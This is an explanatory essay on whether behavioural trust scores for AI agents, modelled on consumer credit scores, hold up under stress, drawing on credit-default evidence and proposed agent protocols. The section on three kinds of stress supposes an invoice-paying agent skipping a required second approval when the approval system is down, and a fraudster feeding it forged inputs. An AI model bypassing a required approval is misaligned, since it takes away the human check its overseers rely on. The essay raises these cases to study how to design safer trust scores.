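# Why behavioural trust scores learned in calm conditions may fail under stress

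## What is a behavioural trust score, and what does it decide?

A behavioural trust score is a number that summarises the past conduct of a person, firm or AI agent to help someone decide how much to trust them. The oldest large-scale example is the consumer credit score. American department stores and finance companies began scoring borrowers in the late 1950s, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), and most of the largest banks and card issuers had followed by the end of the 1970s. Engineers now propose similar scores for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things such as make payments, change code or send messages.

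Lenders and engineers both assume that past behaviour is a guide to future behaviour. In routine cases, this is usually true. But most of the recorded behaviour comes from ordinary days, and the most important decisions often have to be made in unusual conditions.

### How lenders build a credit score

A modeller takes a sample of old accounts, records what each looked like at some past date, and then checks what happened over the next 18 to 24 months. Accounts that fell seriously behind in that window (90 days late is a common threshold) are "bads", and the rest are "goods". Bads are scarce, so the modeller has to seek them out; the Federal Reserve Board mentions a rule of thumb of at least 1,500 bads. The sample also lacks repayment records for applicants the lender turned away. Nobody knows how they would have paid, and no lender wants to make bad loans to find out, so the modeller estimates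 their outcomes.

The next step is to find what set the goods and bads apart at the time of the snapshot. A credit file can yield hundreds of candidate facts, and a typical model keeps eight to fifteen of them. The modeller cuts each into ranges (say, a card balance below 50 per cent of its limit, between 50 and 90, or above 90) and fits a logistic regression, which has this form:

log(chance of good ÷ chance of bad) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

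Each x records a fact about the borrower, each b is the weight that best fits the old accounts, and b₀ is a baseline shared by all borrowers. Rescaling turns the result into points that add up to a score on a familiar scale, such as the 300 to 850 range of FICO, the most common score in the United States. Before release, the modeller tests the score on a "hold-out" portion of the sample that was not used in the fitting. This is a fair check against overfitting, but the hold-out accounts normally come from the same years as the rest.

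Lenders use the score by picking a cut-off, the score below which they will not lend. Each lender sets its own, weighing extra business against extra losses. A cut-off is worthwhile because risk varies widely between borrowers. In figures that the Federal Reserve Board took from FICO's maker, about 40 per cent of new accounts went bad among people scoring under 520, compared with less than 1 per cent among those scoring 760 or above.

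The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter from the US bank regulator's manual for examiners, distinguishes application scoring from behaviour scoring. Application scoring assigns points to the information on an applicant's form, such as income, length of employment and whether they rent or own their home. Behaviour scoring uses the bank's own history with an existing cardholder, including payments, patterns of use and past lateness, to inform decisions such as whether to raise a credit limit, authorise a purchase or start collections. An agent trust score is more like behaviour scoring, because whoever runs the system watches the agent's conduct and widens or narrows its authority as the record grows.

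### Rank ordering and calibration

A score has good rank ordering if it puts riskier cases below safer ones, whatever the overall level of failure. It is well calibrated if the failure rate it implies matches the rate that occurs. A score can lose calibration and still rank cases correctly.

The borrowers below are invented, with 1,000 at each score. Suppose the lender earns $60 on each repaid loan, loses $1,000 on each failed one, and lends to anyone who scores 640 or above. Then a bad year triples every failure rate.

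| Score | Failures per 1,000, calm year | Average profit per loan | Failures per 1,000, bad year | Average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | 10 | $49 | 30 | $28 |
| 700 | 20 | $39 | 60 | −$4 |
| 640 | 50 | $7 | 150 | −$99 |
| 580 | 120 | −$67 | 360 | −$322 |

The groups still rank in the same order, so someone who tested only the ranking would find nothing wrong. Yet the lender's 3,000 loans have gone from a profit of about $95,000 to a loss of about $74,000, and the old cut-off now admits two groups that lose money. Raising the cut-off to 760 would fix new lending once the lender notices the problem, but it would not help with the loans already made.

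The regression shows why we should expect this pattern. If times get harder for everyone equally, the baseline b₀ falls, every borrower's odds of repaying shrink by the same factor, and the ranking stays the same. The ranking fails only when the change affects borrowers unequally, in ways that the old weights do not capture.

Bank examiners treat this drift as routine. In an FDIC example, a bank expects 1 in 20 customers at a given score to go bad, finds that 5 in 20 do, and has to recalibrate. In the same chapter, dated March 2007, the FDIC warned that models built in years of strong growth might predict poorly in a recession. FICO says its score ranks borrowers and was never meant as a fixed estimate of risk. Repayment odds at a given score peaked early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when government stimulus and lenders' leniency held defaults down, and have since slipped back. FICO also says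 the ranking holds across economic cycles, but it has an interest in that claim, and the defaults of 2007–2009 test it harder than the pandemic did.

### The formula behind many agent scores

Agent scores often start from something much simpler than a regression. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula for rating strangers in online markets:

score = (successes + 1) ÷ (successes + failures + 2)

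The formula assumes that each transaction is a draw with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and that before any evidence every value of that chance is equally likely. Once some outcomes are known, the remaining uncertainty about that chance follows a beta distribution, and the formula gives its average. A newcomer starts at 1/2. Seven successes and one failure give 8/10. An agent that completes 998 of 1,000 tasks scores 999/1,002, or about 0.997.

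The formula doesn't include stakes or conditions. If two out of a thousand transactions go wrong, the score is 0.997, whether they were $5 refunds on quiet afternoons or $50,000 transfers during a banking outage. One more failure lowers the score to about 0.996, whether it cost $5 or bankrupted the company.

Jøsang and Ismail offered two adjustments. The first gives more weight to feedback on high-value transactions, so that many trivial sales cannot dominate a rating. This helps only if the record contains some large transactions. The second is a forgetting factor, which shrinks old feedback a little each time new feedback arrives, because behaviour changes. But with a factor of 0.9, a failure fifty tasks ago carries about half of one per cent of the weight of a new one, so failures during a rare outage soon have almost no effect on an agent's score.

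Researchers who work on AI agents use the formula. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), an experiment with negotiating language models, each model sorts its counterparts' public actions into positive and negative, and ordinary code then computes the score, starting from 0.5. Forgetting keeps these scores between 1/12 and 11/12, however long the record. In *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, an agent's score helps determine its tier and how much its vote counts.

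### What a high score unlocks in current designs

AGTP-TRUST borrows most directly from consumer credit. It is part of a proposed protocol through which agents would query, hire and pay one another. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, compares agent scores with credit scores layer by layer in a table, and invites Experian, Equifax and TransUnion to score agents. An "issuer", which acts as the credit bureau, computes a score from 0 to 1 using any formula it chooses, then signs it.

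Hood's June 2026 version gives the fuller detail. It names five dimensions that may go into a score:

- provenance, or how well the agent's identity checks out
- attestation, meaning technical evidence about how the agent ran
- behavioural history, which includes breaches of permission, overspent budgets and time in service
- the opinion of other agents
- compliance with policy

Every score carries a timestamp, and the suggested maximum age depends on the action: 24 hours for a read-only query, five minutes for an action that changes something external, and 30 seconds for a purchase. The design therefore accounts for stakes through the age of the score. But a score used for a purchase need not include evidence from purchases of that size, and one that is 20 seconds old may still summarise only routine queries.

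AGTP-TRUST is only a proposal. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The version of 30 October 2026 has no formal IETF standing, and Hood calls it an early working draft with some parts unfinished. Whoever reads the score decides what a high one allows. They might accept requests above some threshold and send the rest to a human, or refuse to let a low scorer take on delegated work.

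Another Internet-Draft does put figures on it. Sharif (2026), in *ATTP*, sorts agents into five levels by a score out of 100 and gives each level a spending limit:

| Level | Score | Limit per payment | Needed for promotion to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0–19 | $0 | – |
| L1 | 20–39 | $10 | 5 successful actions, 24 hours |
| L2 | 40–59 | $100 | 20 successful actions, 7 days |
| L3 | 60–79 | $1,000 | 100 successful actions, 30 days |
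| L4 | 80–100 | $50,000 | 500 successful actions, 90 days |

The last step multiplies the limit by fifty. An agent that starts at the bottom could reach the top limit after 625 successful actions and a little over four months, and the promotion rule sets no minimum size for those actions. Sharif also requires a spotless anomaly record and the owner's manual sign-off for the last promotion, and the system must flag any payment far outside the agent's usual range, which a first $50,000 payment certainly would be. Still, this is the clearest case I know of in which many small successes qualify an agent for one large action. The June draft was due to lapse on 5 December 2026.

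AgentTrust, from the software company Red Hat, tests the agent instead of waiting for a record to build up. According to Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), the software reads an agent's declaration of what it can do and writes test requests from it. For a weather agent, some requests fall within the declared job (the weather in Paris), some well outside it (schedule a meeting), and some just outside it (how much snow fell on Boston last winter). A language model grades each reply from 0 to 1. If the tester can see inside the agent, the software also checks which tools the agent called. Calling a declared tool on an out-of-scope request halves the score for that reply. A single call to an undeclared tool, in any test, sets the agent's whole trust score to zero, even if the written reply was a refusal.

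That last rule differs from the beta formula, in which one serious breach among a thousand tasks barely changes the score. AgentTrust is open source, but Red Hat does not offer it as a supported product, and so far it covers only single exchanges. A good score is a reason to send an agent work, but the software audits agents after the fact and does not yet block anything while they run.

The design furthest into real use is ERC-8004, a draft standard for the public blockchain Ethereum. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three shared registries for agents' identities, feedback from their clients, and independent checks of their work. In a later draft on Ethereum's standards site, a client leaves a score from 0 to 100 with optional tags, and any program on the blockchain can read the average. The standard leaves others to build more elaborate scoring and to decide what a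 good average should entitle an agent to do. In practice, a good average would mostly help an agent win work from strangers.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, measured the use of the identity and feedback registries, which went live on 29 January 2026. By 13 May, the registries held more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 feedback records across three blockchains. Most of the agents were placeholders, and only 3 to 15 per cent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and a working address where they could be reached. Over 98 per cent of feedback records have neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, according to *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for safer agent payments, and faking a reputation costs a few cents.

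The standard was designed so that security would increase with the value at risk. Small jobs, such as ordering a pizza, would rely on client feedback, and serious ones, such as a medical diagnosis, would get independent checks. Client feedback was already running when Xiong and colleagues did their study, but they found no confirmed launch of the registry for independent checks on any of the three main networks.

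### Three different things called stress

Whether a record from calm conditions predicts behaviour under stress depends on what changes. For example, an agent that pays invoices for a small firm might have handled 1,000 of them, none above $500, and got 998 right, giving it a beta score of 0.997.

Now a $400,000 invoice arrives. This changes the stakes, meaning the size and reversibility of the harm if the task goes wrong. The question of transfer is whether an error rate of 2 in 1,000 on small invoices also holds for large ones, which may involve stage payments or foreign currencies that the agent has rarely handled. Even if it does, the expected loss is at most $1 on a $500 invoice but up to $800 on this one, so a score that was good enough for the first job may not be good enough for the second.

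Even when the amounts stay the same, an agent can come under more pressure, meaning conditions that make breaking a rule useful for finishing a task, such as a deadline, a shortage or a failing tool. Suppose that the agent must get a second person's approval before paying a new supplier. Normally that person answers within minutes, so obeying the rule causes little delay. Then one evening the approval system is down and the payment is due at midnight. The agent's 998 successes may not predict whether it will obey the rule now, because they may not include a single case in which it had any reason to skip approval. Test design can add to this problem. AgentTrust leaves failed tool calls out of its scoring, which is fair to the agent because the failure isn't its fault, but here we need to know how an agent behaves after a tool fails. An outage can also be a common shock that hits many agents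 at once, much as a recession hits many borrowers. As with the table of borrowers, we then need to know whether failure rates jump together and whether the best-scoring agents are still the safest.

An adversary poses a further problem because they choose the conditions the agent faces. A fraudster who sends the agent a forged change of bank details picks that input deliberately, rather than drawing at random from the firm's invoices. Two errors in 1,000 ordinary requests is a reassuring rate, but someone who finds out what caused those errors can send the same input every day. The question is whether a record of ordinary requests can help predict how the agent will handle requests designed to make it fail.

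The adversary may also have a good score. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly by praising each other and partly through honest sales.

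## Did credit scores break down in downturns?

In 2005–2006, about 2 per cent of American borrowers with a FICO score of 650–670 defaulted. By 2007–2008, borrowers with that default rate had scores of about 710–720. Jennings, FICO's chief research officer, gave these figures in *Credit Scores Aren't Broken, But Are Being Enhanced With New Analytics*, but maintained that the score still separated good payers from bad ones. On this account, the score's calibration failed badly, but its ranking of borrowers survived. Evidence from outside FICO mostly agrees, though it shows that the ranking deteriorated more than the company suggests.

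### What the shift did to a fixed cut-off

Suppose a lender decided in 2006 that it could bear a 2 per cent default rate on its riskiest loans, and so set its cut-off score at 660. Two years later, borrowers with a 2 per cent default rate had scores of about 715, so the old cut-off allowed loans that were riskier than the lender had intended. If the lender had also based its interest rates on the old default rates, it was charging borrowers who scored between 660 and 715 too little.

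Default rates changed more for mortgages. *Credit Score Stability in a Changing Risk Environment* (2009), a study by FICO's main competitor, VantageScore, found that the default rate on new mortgages at a score of 750 rose from 0.4 per cent in June 2003–June 2005 to 2.4 per cent in June 2006–June 2008. (VantageScore's scale then ran from 501 to 990, so its 750 is not a FICO 750. The chart is cumulative, so the figures seem to cover everyone at 750 or above.) A lender with 10,000 such loans would have expected 40 defaults based on the earlier rate and had 240. In California, default rates on new mortgages rose by more than 900 per cent. But when VantageScore excluded mortgages, the 2006–2008 curve looked much like those of earlier years, so a lender that watched only its other loans would have had little warning.

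Both companies told lenders to raise their cut-offs, but it is hard to know how far. Jennings proposed including an economic forecast in the calculation so that lenders could adjust their cut-offs before the losses occurred. How well this works depends on how accurate the forecast is. In an expansion, scores overstate risk instead, and a lender that leaves its cut-off high turns away people who would have repaid.

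Some cut-offs are also hard to change. According to American Banker's *Borrower Behavior Shifts Impact Credit Score Values*, VantageScore chief executive Barrett Burns objected when the FDIC proposed using credit scores to help define subprime loans in its rules on what banks pay for deposit insurance. A cut-off in a regulation stays the same while the risk at that score changes. Sharif's draft payment limits for AI agents, which tie fixed dollar amounts to fixed score bands, would have the same weakness.

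These companies sell scores, so their admissions about default levels are more convincing than their claims about ranking. They did test the ranking, though. VantageScore built its model on 2003–2005 records and found that in 2006–2008 default rates still rose at each step down the scale, even in California, although the curve had flattened slightly among the best borrowers.

FICO worked in the opposite direction, taking a score built on the unusually calm years 2011–2013 and testing it on mortgages from April 2006 to April 2008. In this out-of-time test, rejecting the lowest-scoring 30 per cent of accounts would have removed about 62 per cent of the bad ones. FICO's previous score did almost exactly as well, even though FICO had fitted it to those same loans.

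That is a good result for a score from calm years, but FICO designed the newer score after the crisis, when it already knew which kinds of loan had failed. Both companies' tests also stop by mid-2008, before the worst of the recession.

### Late payments in each score band

The Federal Reserve, which does not sell credit scores, published *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates* (2025) by its staff economists Adams, Barnes and colleagues. The paper groups borrowers by their credit scores a year earlier and tracks the percentage of their balances at least 30 days overdue. The quarterly figures, in the Federal Reserve's *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates, Accessible Data* (2025), run from 2000 to the third quarter of 2025. Subprime here means a score below 620, near prime means 620 to 719, and prime means anything higher.

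| Quarter | Cards, subprime | Cards, near prime | Cards, prime | Car loans, subprime | Car loans, near prime | Car loans, prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2005 | 16.84 | 3.63 | 0.71 | 8.92 | 1.78 | 0.26 |
| Q2 2009 | 23.08 | 9.32 | 2.36 | 13.76 | 2.80 | 0.39 |
| Q4 2019 | 13.57 | 4.24 | 0.90 | 11.52 | 1.97 | 0.22 |
| Q2 2021 | 8.88 | 2.38 | 0.49 | 8.66 | 1.26 | 0.16 |
| Q3 2025 | 16.28 | 5.67 | 1.28 | 15.78 | 2.92 | 0.33 |

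The order of the bands does not reverse in any of the 103 quarters, for cards or car loans. The test is coarse because the three bands are wide, so a score could rank many people wrongly within a band without the test detecting it. But unlike the companies' tests, this one covers the whole recession.

Between 2005 and 2009, late payments on car loans rose by roughly half in every band, much as the failure rates of the invented borrowers in the earlier example all tripled together. On credit cards, however, the subprime rate rose by a little over a third, while the near-prime rate more than doubled and the prime rate more than tripled. At the end of 2005, a dollar of subprime card debt was about 24 times as likely to be late as a dollar of prime card debt. By mid-2009, it was about 10 times as likely.

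Scores still ranked card borrowers in the right order, but separated them less sharply. Part of this change may come from how the debts were counted, because the figures leave out those that lenders had already written off, and subprime borrowers probably had more of them. But VantageScore's curve also flattened at the top. Lenders tend to give their best-scoring customers the largest limits and the lowest rates, which leaves little margin to absorb a tripling of late payments.

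### Seven million subprime mortgages

Subprime mortgages are a harder test of ranking, because defaults were worst there and critics said that scores had failed. In *Credit Scoring and Loan Default*, Bhardwaj and Sengupta (2015) studied more than seven million subprime mortgages from 2000 to 2006, using a database that covers over 90 per cent of securitised subprime mortgages.

They began by grouping the loans by year of origination, so that each year's loans form a "cohort". Within a cohort, they sorted borrowers into FICO groups 40 points wide and estimated each group's chance of surviving two years without falling 90 days behind. The estimate works month by month:

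S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − d₂₄/n₂₄)

Here n is the number of loans still running at the start of a month and d is the number that default in it. A borrower who pays off the loan early simply leaves the count. The measure of the score's performance is then the difference between neighbouring groups:

gap = S(higher-scoring group) − S(next group down)

A positive gap means that the score ranked the two groups correctly. Both groups come from the same cohort and went through the same housing market and economy, so comparing them cancels out much of what happened to everyone. For the same reason, the measure cannot detect a failure of calibration. If every group's default rate tripled, all the gaps would stay positive and triple in size.

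Bhardwaj and Sengupta calculated the gaps first from the raw data and then after adjusting for other features of the loans and the local economy. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

| Step up in score | 2000 loans, raw | 2006 loans, raw | 2000 loans, adjusted | 2006 loans, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 540 to 540–579 | 8.17 | 5.52 | 4.34 | 8.05 |
| 540–579 to 580–619 | 4.45 | 1.68 | 1.87 | 5.28 |
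| 580–619 to 620–659 | 3.35 | 2.10 | 2.39 | 4.76 |
| 700–739 to 740 and over | 0.91 | 7.84 | 1.54 | 2.71 |

In the raw figures for low scorers, a higher score went with a much smaller gain in safety in 2006 than in 2000. When borrowers were grouped into 20-point bands, the ranking reversed in places. Loans made in 2006 to borrowers who scored 580–599 survived slightly less often than loans to those who scored 560–579, by about 0.3 percentage points. Among adjustable-rate loans the reversal was 0.7 points, and there was another, of 0.3 points, just above a score of 600.

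Credit scores appeared to deteriorate because lenders increasingly let a high score make up for a risky loan. Each extra percentage point of loan-to-value (the debt as a share of the home's price) went with a score about 0.3 points higher among loans from 2000, and 0.9 points higher by 2004. Lenders also shifted their low-documentation loans, those with incomplete proof of income or assets, towards people with better scores. In 2000, 59 per cent of these borrowers scored below 620, but only 36 per cent did in 2006. A borrower at 600 might therefore be more reliable than one at 560 and still have the riskier mortgage. Once the researchers adjusted for such differences, the deterioration disappeared. They concluded that the score's ranking of borrowers had stayed fairly stable, and that lenders had relied on it too heavily.

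This seems a fair judgement of the score, but a judgement based only on what lenders could have known would be less favourable. The adjustments include events after the loan, such as local unemployment rising or the house becoming worth less than the debt, which nobody could have factored into a decision in 2006.

The wider adjusted gaps of 2006 also need careful interpretation, because gaps widen automatically when defaults rise. Ratios from the paper's regressions are less sensitive to this. Other things being equal, borrowers scoring 740 or more defaulted at 0.19 times the rate of those under 540 on loans from 2004, and at 0.33 times the rate on loans from 2006. Groups with higher scores defaulted less in both cohorts, but the top group's relative advantage shrank, much as it did in the credit card figures.

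The same distortion is likely when trust scores are used to assign riskier work. If the agents with the highest scores get the hardest jobs, they may fail more often than lower-scoring agents even though they are more reliable at any given job. Raw failure rates would then hide the score's usefulness.

### Two tests of behavioural scores in China

Online lenders in China score borrowers using much richer records of behaviour than a credit file holds, including phone use, shopping and daily payments. A sudden policy change let researchers test these scores. On 17 November 2017, China's central bank published draft rules to restrict shadow banking, which is lending outside the ordinary banking system. The rules cut off much of the money behind online loans, and borrowers who had relied on replacing one loan with another could no longer do so.

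Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?*, obtained about 344,000 personal loans that an unnamed Chinese lender had made between May and September 2017, with repayments up to October 2018. The scores therefore came from before the shock, and many of the outcomes came after it. The researchers compared three ways of predicting default:

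- the lender's own machine-learning score
- a standard regression on credit card and bank records
- a regression that also used phone and shopping data

They judged each by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter had a riskier score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Over the whole period, the lender's score reached 0.64, the regression on bank records 0.59, and the regression on all the data 0.61. All three got worse after the shock, though the lender's score declined the least. Some of the decline may simply be because the information behind each prediction was months old by then.

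The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers tested the regressions on the same loans they had fitted them to, which makes the regressions look better, while the lender had trained its score on more data. When the researchers instead fitted the regressions to customers from 2015–2016, the lender's score performed better even in normal months, and its lead grew after the shock.

In *Fintech Credit Risk Assessment for SMEs*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used 1.8 million loans from MYbank, Ant Group's online bank for small traders on Alibaba's shopping sites. They fitted their models on loans from March to May 2017 and tested them on loans from July and August. A traditional scorecard with traditional data had an AUC of 0.72. Adding MYbank's data on payments, customer ratings and similar behaviour raised this to 0.76. A random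 forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.80 with the traditional data and 0.84 with all the data. The AUC of the random forest with all the data was 0.11 higher than the traditional scorecard's in the two months before the shock and 0.14 higher in the two months after it.

The paper gives only the difference for those months, not the separate values. The newer method's lead would widen if it held steady while the old one got worse, but also if both got worse and the old one did so faster. The shock was also mild. Over the following year, the share of bad loans rose from 1.74 to 1.87 per cent across Chinese banks and from 1.23 to 1.3 per cent at MYbank. Huang and colleagues say the method has yet to be tested in other kinds of financial shock.

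AUC measures only ranking, so it would not reveal that every borrower's predicted risk was half the true figure. Gambacorta and colleagues come nearest to checking the levels of predicted risk by comparing people who defaulted in the two months before the rules came out with those who defaulted in the two months after. The regressions had given the later defaulters predicted risks about 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points lower, while the lender's score showed no clear difference. But a calibration test has to include the people who repaid, so that predicted default rates can be compared with actual ones, and neither paper reports such a test for the months after the shock. In the first study, the lender's default rate rose by 3 percentage points by the end of December 2017. The lender responded by raising its minimum score, so it evidently did not expect the old cut-off to produce the old default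 rate.

These two papers are also weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be. They share two authors and study the same shock in the same country, and one author of the second worked for Ant Group. Both sets of repayment records end in 2018, so they cannot show how fintech lenders' models coped in 2021–2023, when pandemic relief faded and late payments climbed in the United States. The papers do support the claim that fresher data and more flexible models can make a ranking more robust in a moderate credit squeeze.

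### When relief kept distress off the record

In 2008, missed payments generally appeared on borrowers' credit files. But during the pandemic, lenders let millions of borrowers pause their payments, and credit files showed the paused loans as if the borrowers were still paying. Homeowners who paused their mortgages saw their scores rise by 14 points on average, compared with 7 points for those who did not, according to a Federal Reserve analysis that Surane described in *Fed: Almighty credit score isn't as reliable POST-COVID*.

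Some of that gain in scores was deserved. PYMNTS's *NY Fed Research Says Mortgage Forbearance Skews Credit Scores* reports the New York Fed's finding that many borrowers who paused their mortgage payments had saved money or paid down other debts, partly with stimulus cheques, and could reasonably expect to resume paying. But it also reports that about 4 per cent of mortgage borrowers could become seriously delinquent with no sign of it yet on their files, so lenders might make loans they should not. A lender who saw only a higher score could not tell whether it reflected better finances or hidden trouble.

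Borrowers' later behaviour suggests that hidden trouble was common enough to matter. *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency* (2023), an essay from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, follows people whose scores had been below 600 three years earlier and above 600 one year earlier. Before the pandemic, this group's late card payments followed much the same pattern as the whole population's. Afterwards, the gap widened and stayed wide. The essay calls this suggestive evidence that people who improved their scores during the pandemic were less secure than those who had improved theirs earlier. If so, the scores partly failed to rank borrowers correctly, because people with the same score differed in risk depending on how they had reached it.

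Inflated scores also distort the default rate of every band. Suppose 1,000 people are below the subprime line, of whom 700 have a 15 per cent chance of default and 300 have a 5 per cent chance. Another 1,000 people above the line each have a 2 per cent chance. The default rate below the line is therefore 12 per cent. If payment relief lifts the 300 safer subprime borrowers over the line, the default rate rises to 15 per cent below it and about 2.7 per cent above it, although nobody's risk has changed.

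In the United States, the subprime share of borrowers fell from 22.1 per cent at the end of 2019 to 17.6 per cent in early 2022, then climbed back to 20.0 per cent by the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve. *The Effects of Credit Score Migration on Subprime Auto Loan and Credit Card Delinquencies* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024), as summarised by Adams and colleagues, shows that such movement between credit score bands largely explains the high rates of late payment among subprime borrowers. This helps explain why late payments on subprime car loans reached 15.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the highest since the series began in 2000 and above the 2009 peak of 14.2 per cent, while the rate for all car loans was 3.9 per cent, below its 2009 peak of 4.6 per cent.

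Whatever the cause, borrowers with a given score were still more likely to pay late in late 2025 than before the pandemic. Compared with the end of 2019, late card payments were up by 20 per cent among subprime borrowers, 34 per cent among near-prime borrowers and 42 per cent among prime borrowers. For car loans, the increases were 37, 48 and 50 per cent respectively. Late card payments, at least, had levelled off since 2024. These increases came without a recession comparable to that of 2007–2009, so a lender that waited for an official downturn before checking its cut-offs would have missed them.

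Hidden distress is only one of several explanations. Adams and colleagues point to households building up debt again as stimulus money ran out, and to higher car prices and interest rates, which raised monthly car payments by nearly 30 per cent between 2020 and 2023. Banks also lent more freely for a time. Stavins (2025), in *Are Recently Issued Credit Card Accounts More Risky?*, found that nearly 6 per cent of card accounts opened in 2022 were delinquent within a year, compared with just over 4 per cent of those opened in 2019. Stavins also found that banks had since tightened lending again.

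Stavins also divided accounts into fifths by FICO score, which should make the results less sensitive to people crossing a fixed score cutoff. In the lowest fifth, the share of accounts becoming delinquent each month rose from 0.73 per cent in April 2021 to 1.95 per cent in December 2024, although the overall rate was falling at the end of that period. The lowest scorers were still the most likely to fall behind, so the ranking was still informative. FICO likewise reports that, for card accounts, repayment odds still differ sharply between people with high and low scores on its own measure.

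The same pattern appeared later with student loans. Cox Automotive's *end of student loan relief reshapes auto lending* says the pause in student loan payments, and the way lenders reported it, made credit scores less predictive of how car loans turned out. Its evidence is that serious delinquencies stayed historically high for three years, which bears more on the overall level of default than on how well scores ranked borrowers by risk.

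When relief ended, the missing information began to reappear in credit files. Student loan delinquencies hit a record in 2025, as Anand reported for Reuters, and young adults' scores fell the most. In FICO's figures, the share of people with scores between 600 and 749 dropped from 38.1 per cent in 2021 to 33.8 per cent in 2025, with more people at both extremes.

### House prices could outweigh the score

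The ranking that survived all this is a ranking of people who face the same conditions at the same time. Bhardwaj and Sengupta include figures from their earlier research that show what happens when conditions differ. The figures cover subprime mortgages with a low introductory interest rate for the first two years. The table gives default rates relative to top-quarter scorers in places where house prices were growing by more than 8 per cent:

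| FICO score | House prices growing by more than 8% | House prices growing by 1% or less, or falling |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 1.0 | 18.8 |
| Bottom quarter | 4.9 | 56.3 |

In both columns, low scorers defaulted more often. But top-quarter borrowers in a flat or falling market defaulted nearly four times as often as bottom-quarter borrowers in a booming one. The local housing market made more difference than the whole range of the score, and the score contained no information about it. Rajan, Seru and Vig have studied why models built on the boom years missed so much of the risk, as have Kiefer and Mayock.

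The collapse of calibration is well established in figures from the companies that sell scores and from the Federal Reserve. It was large in 2007–2009 and has appeared again since 2021. The evidence does not establish a general collapse of ranking, but it does show a narrower spread between good and bad borrowers, a few small reversals among subprime mortgages, and probably some people ranked wrongly after the pandemic. A lender could still put a good deal of trust in the score when choosing between two applicants on the same day, but could be wrong by a factor of six when using it to decide whether a loan was safe enough to make.

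## Why did default models fail when conditions changed?

Mortgage default models failed in the 2000s partly because house prices fell across the United States at once, and the models' data contained few years like that. But forecasts were still wrong even when researchers supplied the actual later prices. Some facts about a loan, such as a small down payment, had become much stronger warnings of default. Lenders who could sell their loans had also stopped checking things buyers could not see, so borrowers with a given score were riskier than they used to be. Researchers disagree about how much each of these contributed, and each would apply to AI agents only under certain conditions.

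### A shock that hits every borrower at once

If 1,000 borrowers each have a 2 per cent chance of defaulting in a year, and they default independently, a lender can expect about 20 defaults a year. Even in the worst year in a thousand, there would be only about 35. Real borrowers share an economy, though, so their defaults cluster.

The simplest way to allow for this is a one-factor credit model. International rules on how much capital banks must hold use a version of it, which the Basel Committee explained in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). The model gives each borrower a level of financial strength each year:

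strength = √ρ × (state of the economy) + √(1 − ρ) × (borrower's own luck)

The economy and the borrower's luck each follow a standard bell curve, and ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' strengths. A borrower defaults if their strength falls below a threshold, which the modeller sets so that the average default rate over all years is p. In a year when the economy is s standard deviations worse than usual, the default rate is:

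N[(N⁻¹(p) + √ρ × s) ÷ √(1 − ρ)]

N turns a position on the bell curve into the probability of falling below it, and N⁻¹ does the reverse.

Suppose the correlation is 0.15 and a borrower's average default risk is 2 per cent, which puts the threshold at −2.05. An economy bad enough to occur once in 25 years is 1.75 standard deviations worse than usual. Multiplying 1.75 by √0.15 gives 0.68, which moves the threshold to about −1.38. Dividing by √0.85 gives −1.49, and the probability of falling below that is 6.8 per cent. The same steps give the other figures here:

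| Average default risk | Typical year | One-in-25 year | One-in-1,000 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| 2% | 1.3% | 6.8% | 17.6% |
| 5% | 3.7% | 14.7% | 31.3% |

The borrowers rank in the same order of risk in every column, but their default rates change. In the one-in-1,000 year, the safest borrowers default about as often as the 2 per cent group does in a one-in-25 year. Their risk also rises the most in proportion, to about 13 times its average, compared with about 9 times for the 2 per cent group. Late credit card payments followed a similar pattern in 2009.

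The "typical year" column shows that borrowers with a true average default risk of 2 per cent default at a rate of only 1.3 per cent in a typical year. A model fitted to such years therefore underestimates the average risk, and underestimates the risk in bad years even more. Adding more borrowers to the data does not help much, because all borrowers face the same economy in a given year. A lender with ten years of records has only ten observations of the economy, however many customers it has. If years are independent, there is about a 66 per cent chance that none of those ten was as bad as a one-in-25 year.

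A shock of this kind seems to have caused much of the rise in subprime defaults. House prices fell by 37 per cent nationally between 2005 and 2009. Recent buyers were the most exposed because they had built up the least equity (the value of the home minus the debt on it). Palmer (2023), in *An IV Hazard Model of Loan Default*, estimated how much of the rise in defaults came from falling prices. Defaults can also push prices down, so Palmer used the size of each city's price swings in the 1980s, well before subprime lending became widespread, to isolate price changes that the lending boom had not caused.

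By this estimate, exposure to falling prices explains about 60 per cent of the differences in default rates between subprime loans made in different years from 2003 to 2007. If the borrowers of 2003 had faced the same prices as those of 2006, about 17 per cent a year would have defaulted instead of 8 per cent.

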